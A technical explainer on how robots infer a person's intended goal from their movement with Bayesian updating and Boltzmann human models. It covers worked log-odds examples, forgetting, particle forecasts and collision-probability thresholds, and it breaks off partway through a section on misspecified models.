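# Tracking a Belief About a Person's Intentions: How Robots Predict Human Movement and How Wrong Models Mislead Them

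## Inferring a person's goal from how they move

Human motion prediction estimates where people will be over the next few seconds so that a robot can plan a path that avoids them. Delivery robots, self-driving cars and small indoor drones all depend on some version of it. In one long-standing approach, the designer gives the robot a model of how a person with a particular intention would move. The robot then tracks the person, computes how well each possible intention explains their motion, and runs the model forward to predict where they will go next.

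The approach dates from the 2000s, and engineers still build on it. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, ran a predictor of this kind on a wheeled robot that shared a room with up to five walking people. Gupta, Aladum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery*, simulated a robot in crowds of up to 200 people. The robot kept separate probabilities for where each nearby person was heading.

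### One room, two places to go

A robot might have to cross a room while a person walks through it towards either a door ahead and to their left or a desk ahead and to their right. The robot can measure where the person is, but not where they mean to go. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses a room like this for its running example, with a small ground vehicle as the robot.

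The person's *state* is what the robot can measure about them at one moment, here their position on the floor. An *action* is what they do next, here the direction of their next step at a fixed walking speed. The robot calculates this direction from two successive measured positions. A *human model* is a rule that gives the probability of each action a person might take, given their state and some *parameters*, the unknown quantities in the rule. In this room, the only parameter is the person's goal. In other settings, a parameter could be how aggressively someone drives or which visual cues they attend to.

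The *hypothesis space* is the set of parameter values the robot considers possible. Here it contains only the door and the desk, so the robot cannot consider that a person might be walking to the window. The *belief* is the robot's current probability distribution over that set, for instance 70% door and 30% desk. The *prior* is the belief before a given set of observations.

The *likelihood* is the probability the human model assigns to the observed action under one parameter value. For example, it could be the probability that a person who wanted the door would take the step they just took. Newcomers often confuse this with the probability that the person wants the door. The likelihoods for the door and the desk need not add up to one, and both can be tiny at the same time.

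### Bayes' rule and log-odds

Write $x$ for the state, $u$ for the action, $g$ for a goal and $b(g)$ for the belief in that goal. When the robot observes an action, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$b_{\text{new}}(g) = \frac{P(u \mid x, g)\, b(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(u \mid x, g')\, b(g')}$$

The robot multiplies each goal's prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities again sum to one. The result becomes the prior for the next observation.

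With two goals there is a more convenient form. The *log-odds* $L$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the same for both goals, cancels out of it:

$$L = \ln\frac{b(g_1)}{b(g_2)}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} = L + \ln\frac{P(u \mid x, g_1)}{P(u \mid x, g_2)}$$

Log-odds of 0 mean an even split. To turn any other value back into a probability for the first goal, compute $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

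Using logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The amount an action adds depends on the person's state and the human model, not on the robot's prior belief. A robot that starts out undecided therefore adds the same number after observing a step as one that starts out nearly sure of the desk. For more than two goals, a program can keep one logarithm per goal and subtract a shared normalizing term, as Lu and colleagues do to prevent numerical instability.

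The log-odds form also shows when an observation is informative. If both goals make an action equally probable, the ratio is one, its logarithm is zero, and the belief does not change. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies this by having the robot compute, for every state, how much the person's predicted next action differs between the candidate goals. The robot treats states with large differences as the ones where observing the person will be informative.

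### A Gaussian around the heading

To calculate how likely each goal is, the robot needs a specific human model. The simpler of the two in this report assumes that a person's heading follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on the direct bearing to their goal, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Bansal and colleagues set $\sigma$ to $\pi/4$ radians, or 45 degrees, for both goals. This makes the model loose, since roughly a third of a person's steps would point more than 45 degrees away from their goal.

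Now fix the geometry. Measure headings in degrees from straight ahead, with left as positive. The first goal, $g_1$, lies at +45 degrees and the second, $g_2$, at −45 degrees, and both are far enough away that these bearings hardly change as the person walks. The heading noise is 45 degrees. The person takes a step with heading $m$. The two bell curves have the same width, so their constants cancel, and the evidence is

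$$\ln\frac{P(m \mid g_1)}{P(m \mid g_2)} = \frac{(m+45)^2-(m-45)^2}{2\cdot 45^2} = \frac{180\,m}{4050} = \frac{m}{22.5}$$

So a heading of $m$ degrees adds $m/22.5$ to the log-odds for the first goal.

Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 and the person steps straight towards $g_1$, with $m = 45$. Under $g_1$, the density is at its peak of about 0.00887 per degree. Under $g_2$, the same heading is 90 degrees off, or two standard deviations, and the density is about 0.00120. Multiplying each density by its prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.00443 and 0.00060. Dividing 0.00443 by their sum, 0.00503, gives 0.88, so a single step raises the robot's probability for $g_1$ from 0.5 to 0.88. Using log-odds gives the same result in fewer steps, since 45/22.5 = 2 and $1/(1+e^{-2})$ is about 0.88.

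| Heading of the step | Added to log-odds for $g_1$ | Belief in $g_1$, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| −45° | −2 | 0.12 |
| 0° | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10° | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 45° | 2 | 0.88 |
| 90° | 4 | 0.98 |

In the last row, a step at 90 degrees points well past $g_1$, yet it counts twice as much in favor of $g_1$ as a step directly at it. This is because the update depends only on how well the heading fits one goal relative to the other, and this heading fits $g_1$ rather badly but $g_2$ far worse.

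### The Boltzmann model and beta

A Gaussian heading is fine on an open floor. It is less help when a wall stands between the person and the door, or when the action is a push on a car's accelerator. The *Boltzmann model* covers those cases by asking how valuable each action is to the person, and making an action's probability grow exponentially with that value:

$$P(u \mid x, g) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u,g)}}{\sum_{u'} e^{\beta Q(x,u',g)}}$$

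Here $Q(x,u,g)$ is the value of taking action $u$ in state $x$ to someone who wants to reach $g$. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues flew a small quadcopter around a walking person. They defined $Q$ as the negative of the sum of the step's length and the straight-line distance left to the goal after the step. A step straight toward the goal scores highest, a sideways step scores lower, and a step backwards scores lowest.

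The coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how closely actions follow value. At $\beta = 0$, every exponential equals one, so all actions are equally probable. As $\beta$ grows, the best action takes almost all the probability, and the model describes a near-perfect optimizer. An action worth one unit more than another is $e^{\beta}$ times as probable, so a value of beta is meaningful only relative to the units of $Q$. A beta that suits distances in metres will be badly wrong for distances in centimetres.

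The two human models are closely related. On an open floor with a distant goal, a step of length $d$ at an angle $\varphi$ to the goal's bearing shortens the remaining distance by about $d\cos\varphi$, so the Boltzmann probability is proportional to $e^{\beta d\cos\varphi}$. When $\beta d$ is large, this is very nearly a Gaussian in $\varphi$ with variance $1/(\beta d)$, in squared radians, so assuming a high beta is equivalent to assuming small heading noise.

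In the two-goal example, a step at +45 degrees points straight at $g_1$ and at right angles to $g_2$, so it adds $\beta d$ to the log-odds. If $\beta d$ is 2, the belief in $g_1$ goes from 0.50 to 0.88, as before. If the designer triples beta, which assumes that people move more precisely, the same step takes the belief to 0.998. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves a related result for robots that learn what a person values: the higher the assumed beta, the more sharply the robot's belief concentrates, whether or not that confidence is warranted.

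Many papers call beta the *rationality coefficient*. Fisac and colleagues prefer *model confidence*, because a low beta indicates that the robot's model fits the person's current motion poorly, not necessarily that the person is irrational. For example, a person who swerves around a spill that the robot cannot detect will look irrational under the robot's model, even though the swerve is sensible.

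### Where the idea came from

Goal inference began as a theory of how people understand each other. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) proposed that an observer has a model of how a rational person plans actions to reach a goal, and inverts it to infer the goal from the actions. The usual name for this, inverse planning, comes from *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe.

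*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reports the fullest test. In the first of its three experiments, sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings followed the Bayesian pattern. While the dot's path was the shortest route to both A and B, participants rated the two about equally likely, and their ratings settled on one goal once the dot moved one step past the obstacle. When the obstacle had a gap and the dot went around anyway, participants lowered their rating of B early, since a dot heading for B would have taken the shortcut. The version of the model that fitted best let the goal change along the way.

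The experiment shows that people judge a dot's goal roughly as the model does, which is good evidence about observers. It is much weaker evidence about how people walk, which a robot has to predict, because it leaves open whether real pedestrians' steps vary as the model assumes.

Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009) applied the idea to robotics in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*. Their method learns from recorded paths how strongly people prefer or avoid each feature of the environment. Because these preferences are tied to features rather than specific locations, the predictor can be reused when the furniture moves or in a different building. Their robots used the predictions to balance their own travel time against disruption to pedestrians.

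Their work also gives a reason for the exponential. Many distributions over paths would reproduce the average features of the recorded ones, and the principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out of these, because it adds the fewest assumptions to the data. In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) derives the exponential by maximizing the entropy $-\int P \ln P$, subject to matching the average features $f$ and to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative to zero makes $\ln P$ equal to a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. $P$ is therefore proportional to $e^{\lambda^{\top} f}$, where $\lambda$ holds the weights, which is the Boltzmann form with the weighted features in place of value.

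There is thus a reason to use the formula, but other models are possible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews this justification and others, but still argues for considering alternatives. Marketing researchers, for example, often assume that people pick the best option after random noise has changed each option's value. The paper's broader objection is that a single noise setting is too simple to describe human limits.

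Bajcsy distinguishes goal inference from two other ways of predicting how people move. Physics-based methods might simply extend a person's current velocity. Pattern-based methods, which are popular with self-driving car companies, train neural networks or other function approximators on past movement. They need a lot of data and can fail in situations unlike those in their training set. Bajcsy judges that goal-based models behave more steadily in unfamiliar situations but are very sensitive to whether the designer has chosen the right value function.

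### Why the robot updates while the person walks

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* that people vary in their intentions, preferences and styles of behavior, so a robot's model has to adapt to the person in front of it. A fixed model of the average person, used in place of a belief, can't do this. If half of all visitors go to the door, the robot can't tell from that statistic where a particular visitor is going, but it can use the visitor's next few steps to update a belief about their goal.

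Instead of guessing, the designer could have the robot avoid every place the person could physically reach (their full forward reachable set). This is safe as long as the assumed top speed is right, but it is often too restrictive to be useful. Someone walking at 1 metre per second can be anywhere within a circle 6 metres across after three seconds. The room in which Lu and colleagues ran their experiments measures 9.6 by 5.4 metres, so a circle that size around a person standing in the middle would block its full width. In one of Bajcsy's comparisons, a robot that planned against the worst case had to leave the environment entirely.

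An overly cautious robot can stop moving altogether, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, describes the usual mechanism: the planner enlarges the safety zone around each pedestrian until the zones block every route, and the robot stops even though a person would find a way through. Milder caution can also delay a robot. In *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), a planner that steered clear of predicted pedestrian positions had no collisions in 300 trials, but the share of runs that timed out rose from 7% to 59% as the crowd grew denser. The paper distinguishes this from classic freezing because the robot was waiting for space to clear rather than facing a total lack of collision-free paths.

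A belief over goals helps because the robot can stop avoiding the parts of the room the person probably won't use, but it does not fully prevent freezing. Lu and colleagues found that with several people present, their predictions still filled most of the free space. To make the robot less cautious, they had to assume that anyone standing still would not suddenly move fast. Another part of the problem is how people respond to the robot. *TASC* (2026), on service robots in crowds, attributes freezing to planners that do not model how people make room for a robot. The basic goal models above also leave this out, and Fisac and colleagues state that the person in their model does not react to the robot at all.

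The robot gains free space by relying on the two terms that Bayes' rule multiplies, the likelihood and the prior, and Bansal and colleagues distinguish errors in the two. If the likelihood is wrong, the human model gives actions the wrong probabilities, so each observation adds the wrong amount to the log-odds and more observations may not help. If the prior is wrong, the log-odds start too far towards the wrong goal, and correcting them takes time even with a sound likelihood.

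## Setting up and running the belief update

Each time the robot measures the person's position, it works out which action the person took, updates its belief, predicts the person's movement over the next few seconds and passes the prediction to a planner. The designer chooses how to do each step, and some of these choices determine how quickly the robot detects that someone has changed direction.

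### Choosing the parameters and their values

The designer starts by listing the goals a person might have. Fisac and colleagues suggest using places that people in the building often visit. Yin, Lu and Mou (2025) had less information about likely goals, so in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* they spread 45 candidate goals along the edge of a simulated map and through its middle.

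Beta can take any value from zero upwards, so the designer restricts it to a short list of values. Fisac and colleagues used about ten, spaced on a logarithmic scale because beta's effect depends on ratios. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the predictions far more than going from 10 to 10.1. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, used only a low and a high value. Their program starts at 50/50 and uses the average of the two, weighted by the current belief. A designer can also fix beta in advance. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) chose 10.0 after a search over 1,968 recorded cursor movements whose goals were known. Fixing beta takes less computation at run time, but it assumes that everyone is equally predictable.

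If both the goal and beta are uncertain, the robot needs a joint belief, which is a table with one probability for every pair. Suppose someone walks straight towards the door. This makes "desk, high beta" very improbable, but "desk, low beta" remains plausible for a while, because a low beta allows almost any step. Separate lists for goals and betas could not record that difference. Each added parameter multiplies the size of the table. Five betas and ten goals make 50 pairs, and a third parameter with five values would make 250 combinations. For this reason, Fisac and colleagues left walking speed out of the table and used a running average of recent measurements instead.

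Designers usually begin with equal probabilities for all the pairs. The list of goals normally stays fixed, though *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) lets it change. In that work, a person steers a robot arm and the robot helps. After they open an oven, the next list might include putting food in it.

### Recovering the action

The robot measures positions, but the likelihood needs an action. Fisac and colleagues get one by inverting the motion model, the equation that says where an action takes a person. For someone walking on a flat floor, two successive positions $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, taken $\Delta t$ seconds apart, give a speed and a heading:

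$$v = \frac{\sqrt{(x_2-x_1)^2+(y_2-y_1)^2}}{\Delta t}, \qquad \theta = \operatorname{atan2}(y_2-y_1,\; x_2-x_1)$$

*Bayesian Intention for Enhanced Human Robot Collaboration* (Hernandez-Cruz, Zhang and Youcef-Toumi, 2024) does the same for a hand reaching across a table. The method works only if the measured states are enough to determine the action. Lu and colleagues note that earlier papers had not stated this requirement.

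Measurement errors affect the estimated heading less when the two positions are further apart in time. At 30 measurements a second, a person walking at 1 metre per second moves 3.3 centimetres between measurements, so a sideways error of 1 centimetre in one of them changes the estimated heading by about 17 degrees. Over half a second the person moves 50 centimetres, and the same error changes it by about 1 degree.

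The interval also affects how much evidence the robot counts. Under the Gaussian heading model with the two goals at ±45 degrees, a step straight at one goal adds 2 to the log-odds however short the step is. One second of the same walk therefore adds 60 if the program divides it into thirty steps, but only 4 if it divides it into two. Under the Boltzmann model with distance as its value, a step of length $d$ adds $\beta d$, so a metre of walking adds the same total however many steps it is divided into. Anyone using a heading model has to choose the noise $\sigma$ to suit the interval.

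### Updating in log space

With a joint belief, the update from the previous section becomes

$$\ln b_{\text{new}}(\beta,g) = \ln P(u \mid x;\beta,g) + \ln b(\beta,g) - \ln\!\!\sum_{\beta',g'} P(u \mid x;\beta',g')\,b(\beta',g')$$

Storing probabilities as logarithms keeps very small ones from being rounded to zero. The single-precision numbers common on graphics processors cannot represent positive numbers smaller than about $10^{-45}$. If a goal's probability falls below that, the computer stores zero, and no later evidence can raise it, since zero times anything is zero. The logarithm of such a probability, for example −200, is an ordinary number that later evidence can still raise.

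### Letting the person change their mind

Log-odds as extreme as −200 still take a long time to reverse. The update so far assumes that the person keeps one goal for the whole walk. Suppose someone takes 100 steps straight towards the door, each adding 2 to the log-odds, and then turns towards the desk. Each step towards the desk subtracts 2, so the robot needs another 100 steps to return to an even split. At two steps a second, the robot keeps predicting that the person will go to the door for 50 seconds after the turn.

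The usual remedy is *forgetting*. Before each new observation, the program mixes a small share $\epsilon$ of the initial belief $b_0$ back into the current one. Nakamura and Bansal write it as

$$b_{\text{prior}}(g) = (1-\epsilon)\,b(g) + \epsilon\, b_0(g)$$

With two goals, an even initial belief and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the mixing alone gives each goal a probability of 0.01, so neither goal's probability can be below 0.01 at the start of a step. The table covers the person who heads towards the door for 100 steps and then turns towards the desk.

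| Steps since the turn | Belief in the desk, 2% mixing | Log-odds for the desk, no mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −200 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −198 |
| 2 | 0.42 | −196 |
| 3 | 0.84 | −194 |
| 4 | 0.97 | −192 |

With mixing, the robot recognizes the turn in about four steps, and it would take no longer if the person had first walked a thousand steps towards the door. Fisac and colleagues treat beta similarly. Between observations, their program slowly evens out the belief over its values, which reduces the weight of older evidence.

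Mixing in an even belief amounts to assuming that the person sometimes switches goals at random. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) assumes explicitly that at each step the person keeps their goal with probability $1-\Delta$ and otherwise switches to one of the others, each equally likely. For $N$ goals, the two versions agree when $\Delta = \epsilon(N-1)/N$. In the two-goal example, 2% mixing therefore means a 1% chance of switching at every step, or one switch per 100 steps on average. That is one every 50 seconds at two steps a second but about one every 3 seconds at thirty, so a value of $\epsilon$ copied from another system can't be interpreted without that system's update rate. With 21 goals, 2% mixing gives each one a minimum probability just below 0.001, and the belief takes about one step longer to reflect a turn.

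Forgetting also limits how sure the robot can become. When each step adds 2 to the log-odds of the true goal, the belief in that goal settles at 0.998, so the limit hardly matters. But if the goals are close together and each step adds only 0.1, the belief levels off at about 0.91, however long the person walks. Without forgetting, 100 such steps would take it above 0.9999.

*Real-Time Predictive Modeling and Robust Avoidance of Pedestrians with Uncertain, Changing Intentions* (Ferguson, Luders and colleagues, 2014) compares two models of pedestrians at a crosswalk. One is a hidden Markov model, which allows the pedestrian's goal to change at every step, and the other uses the pedestrian's whole path so far. When pedestrians kept to one route, the whole-path model's certainty grew steadily, while the hidden Markov model's did not. When pedestrians turned back after 18 seconds, the whole-path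 model was slow to adjust and made the largest errors.

Their own method keeps the full history until it detects a change in movement. It compares the most recent stretch of path, typically 10 to 20 positions, with each known pattern of movement. If none of the patterns that fit now also fitted a moment ago, the program resets the probabilities. This method gave the lowest average error on the paths with a turn, but there were only five such paths. The reset requires a detection threshold, which the designer has to set by weighing false alarms against missed changes.

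Yin and colleagues provide a larger test, with 500 simulated paths on which the target picked a new goal every 30 to 100 steps. The target's true beta also varied from one stretch to the next. They compared four predictors:

| Predictor | Average probability given to the true goal | Share of forecasts with the right grid cell as most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal, fixed beta | 0.17 | 0.33 |
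| Fixed goal, learned beta | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Switching goal, fixed beta | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Switching goal, learned beta | 0.34 | 0.61 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from allowing the goal to switch. Learning beta without allowing switches did not help find the goal, because a predictor that rules out a change of goal can only attribute the turn to noisy movement. The simulated targets switched goals at random and followed a Boltzmann model between switches, so the test favors predictors built on those same assumptions. Real people may switch less often, or for reasons a designer could anticipate.

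Some applications don't need forgetting. Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues carry the belief forward unchanged from one video frame to the next, which is reasonable when a person is reaching for one of three objects and the movement is over quickly.

### From the belief to predicted positions

The robot now runs the human model forward. For one goal and one beta, it starts with all the probability on the person's current position and repeats

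$$P_{\tau+1}(x' \mid \beta,g) = \sum_{x}\sum_{u} \mathbb{1}[x' = f(x,u)]\; P(u \mid x;\beta,g)\; P_{\tau}(x \mid \beta,g)$$

Here $f(x,u)$ is the position that action $u$ leads to from $x$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one if that position is $x'$ and zero otherwise. In words, the robot takes each place the person might be, splits its probability among the actions they might take there, and adds up what arrives at each new place. It then averages over the hypotheses, using the belief as weights:

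$$P_{\tau}(x) = \sum_{\beta,g} b(\beta,g)\,P_{\tau}(x \mid \beta,g)$$

The belief affects the robot's plans. Suppose the robot is planning to cross the route to the desk in three seconds. The chance that the person will be in the way is 30% if they are going to the desk and 0.1% if they are going to the door. After one step towards the door, the belief is 0.88 for the door and 0.12 for the desk, so the collision probability is 0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 0.1%, or 3.7%. After a second step towards the door, the belief for the desk is 0.018 and the collision probability is 0.6%. A robot that accepts a collision probability of up to 1% would wait for the second step before crossing.

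These equations hold the belief at its current value for the whole forecast. Lu and colleagues present this as a practical shortcut, since updating the belief at every predicted step would be hard to do in parallel. If each imagined person keeps one goal and one beta throughout, averaging with the current belief is exactly right for a real person whose goal and beta stay the same. But the forecast leaves out the possibility that the person changes their mind partway through. With a 1% chance of switching at each step, the chance of at least one switch in six steps is about 6%. Many of those switches would come too late to matter, but 6% is a lot to ignore when the robot's limit on the chance of a collision is 1%.

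Computing these sums over a grid of positions is slow because, at every predicted step, the program has to go through each combination of beta, goal and action for each position. One of Lu and colleagues' settings has 5 × 10 × 96 = 4,800 combinations per position. The alternative is to simulate imagined people, called *particles*. The program starts each particle at the person's position, draws a goal and a beta for it from the belief, and then draws its actions one after another from the Boltzmann model. The share of particles in a cell at a given moment estimates the probability that the person will be there. *Long-term Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction using Mutable Intention Filter and Warp LSTM* (2020) also uses particles for the belief, and each one represents a guess at the pedestrian's intention.

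The smaller the risk a robot has to measure, the more particles it needs. Yin and colleagues found that going from 100 to 500 particles barely improved their forecasts on their largest map. But their accuracy score is based only on the most likely cell, and a planner with a 1% risk limit depends on the unlikely ones. A 1% risk corresponds to one particle out of 100, or about 82 out of the 8,192 that Lu and colleagues used. With 8,192 particles, the estimate would typically be off by only a tenth of a percentage point.

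Particles have also made goal-based prediction fast enough to compare with neural networks on recorded pedestrians. On one standard set of paths, Yin and colleagues' forecasts for the next 4.8 seconds were off by 0.46 metres on average. They found that SingularTrajectory, a recent neural network, was off by 0.35 metres when they scored only the best of its 20 guesses, but by 1.47 metres when they averaged the errors of all 20. The average is the fairer measure for a robot, which has to plan before it knows which guess was best. Part of the gap between 0.46 and 1.47 metres may still come from the scoring, because Yin and colleagues say they use the mean of their samples as the forecast for this kind of measure, and taking a mean tends to reduce the error.

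### Five people in one room

Lu and colleagues put all these steps together on a real robot, aiming to make the system faster. Earlier systems of this type had handled at most two people, and their robots had moved slowly because the predictions took so long. The system in *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (Bajcsy, Herbert and colleagues, 2018) took about 0.15 seconds per person in simulation to predict 2 seconds ahead on a grid of 25-centimetre cells. Even a tenth of a second matters at walking pace, because a person moving at 1.42 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second can get 24 centimetres closer to each other.

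Lu and colleagues' program keeps a joint belief over the goal and beta, and moves its 8,192 particles in parallel on a graphics processor. It then places the particles on a grid and blurs them slightly to fill the gaps. For one person, ten goals, five betas and ten predicted steps, they measured these times:

| Setting | Time per prediction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, uncompiled Python | 2.493 s |
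| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.229 s |
| Graphics processor, uncompiled | 3.253 s |
| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.008 s |

Eight milliseconds per prediction is about 125 predictions a second. The 300-fold speed-up the paper reports is relative to uncompiled Python. The speed-up over compiled code on an ordinary processor is closer to 30-fold, so a good part of the gain comes from compiling. Yin and colleagues reached about 547 updates a second without a graphics processor, but they used far fewer particles, and their targets were a drone and a four-legged robot.

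In the main experiment, a wheeled robot patrolled a room while five people walked to goals assigned at random from 21 possible places. A fixed camera tracked them 30 times a second. The program predicted their movement three seconds ahead in half-second steps. It made these predictions for all five people 11 times a second, slightly faster than the robot replanned. The robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. A second experiment used eight goals and a planner that tests many random variations on the robot's current controls. The program made 45 predictions a second for two people, and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second.

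Getting this to work took two adjustments, one of which resets the belief about a person to equal probabilities when they leave a goal. The update rule has no mixing term to discount old evidence, so the program discards it only when someone completes a trip. If someone changes their mind halfway across the room, their new movements must outweigh the old evidence before the new goal becomes the most probable.

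The other adjustment deals with the excessive caution described in the previous section. If the camera detects someone standing still, the program gives fast movements a large negative value, which makes their probability practically zero. This frees up space, but the robot then does not expect a standing person to set off briskly, at least until the camera detects that they are moving.

Lu and colleagues observed some near-misses between the robot and people, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the human model and how people moved. For instance, some predictions went straight through obstacles, and people often adjusted their paths in response to the robot. The experiment is strong evidence that a joint belief can run in real time around five people, but it provides little evidence about how safe the resulting robot is, because Lu and colleagues report no count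 of the near-misses and no comparison with another predictor.

### Turning predictions into a collision threshold

The planner needs a rule for deciding which paths are safe enough. Hernandez-Cruz and colleagues place a virtual obstacle between the person's wrist and the most likely goal object. This is simple, but the robot treats a 51% belief the same as a 99% one.

Fisac and colleagues keep the probabilities. For each moment of a possible path, their planner adds up the predicted probabilities of all the positions where the person would collide with the quadcopter. These positions form a 30-centimetre square around the quadcopter, enlarged by the furthest it can stray from its planned path. The planner rejects the path if the sum exceeds the *collision threshold*, which they set at 1%. Lu and colleagues use a much looser limit, putting a heavy penalty on any moment when the collision probability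 is 10% or more.

The threshold and the forgetting rate have to be chosen together. With two goals and 2% mixing, the belief gives each goal a probability of at least 1% right after the mixing step. If a person heading for one of the goals would certainly be in the robot's way at some moment, a planner that uses this belief with a 1% threshold will never accept the path, however long the person has been walking toward the other goal.

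A greater difficulty is that a path consists of many moments. The probability of a collision at some point along it is

$$P_{\text{path}} = 1 - \prod_{\tau} P(\text{no collision at } \tau \mid \text{no collision before } \tau)$$

Computing this exactly requires probabilities for the person's entire future paths, and not only for their position at each moment. Fisac and colleagues judged that too slow for real-time planning. They replaced it with the highest probability at any single moment:

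$$P_{\text{path}} \approx \max_{\tau} P(\text{collision at } \tau)$$

Estimating a path's risk by the risk at its worst moment lets the planner discard a point as soon as that point's own risk is too high, without considering how the robot would get there. The estimate can be too low but never too high, because a path is at least as risky as its worst moment.

If a path has ten moments, each with a collision probability of 0.8%, the highest probability stays under a 1% threshold and the path is accepted. If the moments were independent, the total collision probability would be $1 - 0.992^{10}$, or 7.7%. Fisac and colleagues reject independence as unrealistic and too conservative, with good reason, since someone in the robot's way now will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. The true risk is 0.8% if the same imagined futures cause the collision at all ten moments, and 8% if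 different futures cause it at each moment.

Where a real path falls in that range depends partly on the time step. A person walking at 1 metre per second crosses a 30-centimetre square in about a third of a second. Neighbouring moments therefore mostly share the same collisions when steps are a tenth of a second, but mostly don't when steps are half a second, which moves the total towards the sum.

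Other planners limit the risk of the path as a whole. Ferguson and colleagues' planner, four years earlier, could enforce one limit for each moment and another for the entire path. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) describes methods that divide the total allowed risk among the moments. A total of 1%, split evenly over ten moments, would allow 0.1% at each and rule out the path in the example. This split is stricter than necessary when the same possible collision is counted at several moments, and a robot that already struggles to find free space may then be unable to find an acceptable path.

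Particles give a more direct answer because each one is a complete future path. The planner could count the particles that hit the robot at least once, and so avoid both the maximum and the sum. However, it would have to check every candidate path against thousands of particles. It also could not count them this way after the program had reduced them to a separate grid for each moment, as Lu and colleagues' program does.

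Recent planners still set a risk limit for each moment, including those in *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (2025) and *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026). Both combine the risk from all the people or obstacles present at that moment. Bajcsy and colleagues' 2018 system had also done this, by assuming that people move independently. Lu and colleagues instead use the larger value wherever two people's predictions overlap. If two people each have an 8% chance of being at the same spot, the program records 8%, while the independent calculation gives 15%. Only the 8% figure is within their 10% limit.

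### Testing the replanning defense

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum errs on the side of optimism, but they argue that the robot never has to follow a whole path. It replans constantly, so if the risk at a later moment goes up, it can choose a different path before then.

A 0.8% risk of collision three seconds from now is an average over futures that the robot will soon be able to tell apart. It might combine a 2% chance that the person turns towards the robot's path with a 40% chance of a collision if they do. Once the person has turned, or has clearly not turned, the 0.8% is out of date. The overall risk then depends on how many of the potential collisions the robot can still avoid. If the total risk for the path would be 7.7% without replanning, replanning has to prevent about 87% of the collisions to bring it down to 1%.

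Whether replanning helps depends first on time. Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter plans at up to 0.25 metres per second, a quarter of the person's speed, so it takes 0.6 seconds to move 15 centimetres, half the width of the square it has to clear. In Bajcsy and colleagues' simulation, predicting for one person and making a new plan took another 0.38 seconds on average. The person covers about a metre in the combined time, not counting the steps the belief needs to register the turn. Replanning therefore helps if the person turns three metres away but does very little if they turn at arm's length. It also can't reduce the risk in the moment just ahead, so a robot that keeps accepting a 0.8% risk there actually accumulates it.

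The robot also needs somewhere else to go. Control engineers use the term *recursive feasibility* for a guarantee that a robot with a safe plan now will find another one at the next step. Bajcsy and colleagues list it as future work. Without it, a robot can follow an acceptable path into a position from which every continuation is too risky. Lu and colleagues had their robot continue on its previous path if its search found no collision-free path in the 0.1 seconds available, but that is the one situation in which the defense depends on the robot leaving that path.

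Finally, the new plan has to be based on better predictions than the old one. In Fisac and colleagues' experiments, the robot with beta fixed at a high value replanned just as the others did, but it still came dangerously close to a person walking around a spill because it kept using the same overconfident human model.

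## How a wrong likelihood produces confident errors

Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter with the fixed high beta watched the person go all the way around the spill without correcting its predictions. When the likelihood is wrong, more data can even make a robot more confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Where the belief settles

A human model is *misspecified* when no parameter value in its hypothesis space describes how the person really behaves. The robot can still apply Bayes' rule, and its belief usually approaches certainty anyway. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) traces the study of this problem to Berk in 1966. The central result is that, under certain conditions, the belief concentrates on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth, even if those predictions are poor.

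The measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. Suppose the person's actions really follow the distribution $p_0$, while the human model gives the distribution $p_g$ under goal $g$. The divergence is

$$K(p_0,p_g) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\!\left[\ln \frac{p_0(u)}{p_g(u)}\right]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the log of the ratio of an action's true probability to its modeled probability, averaged over the actions the person really takes. It is zero only if the two distributions agree. It is large if the model gives low probability to actions the person often takes, and infinite if the model gives zero probability to an action the person sometimes takes.

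For two goals, the result follows from adding up log-odds. The average evidence that one observation adds for $g_1$ is

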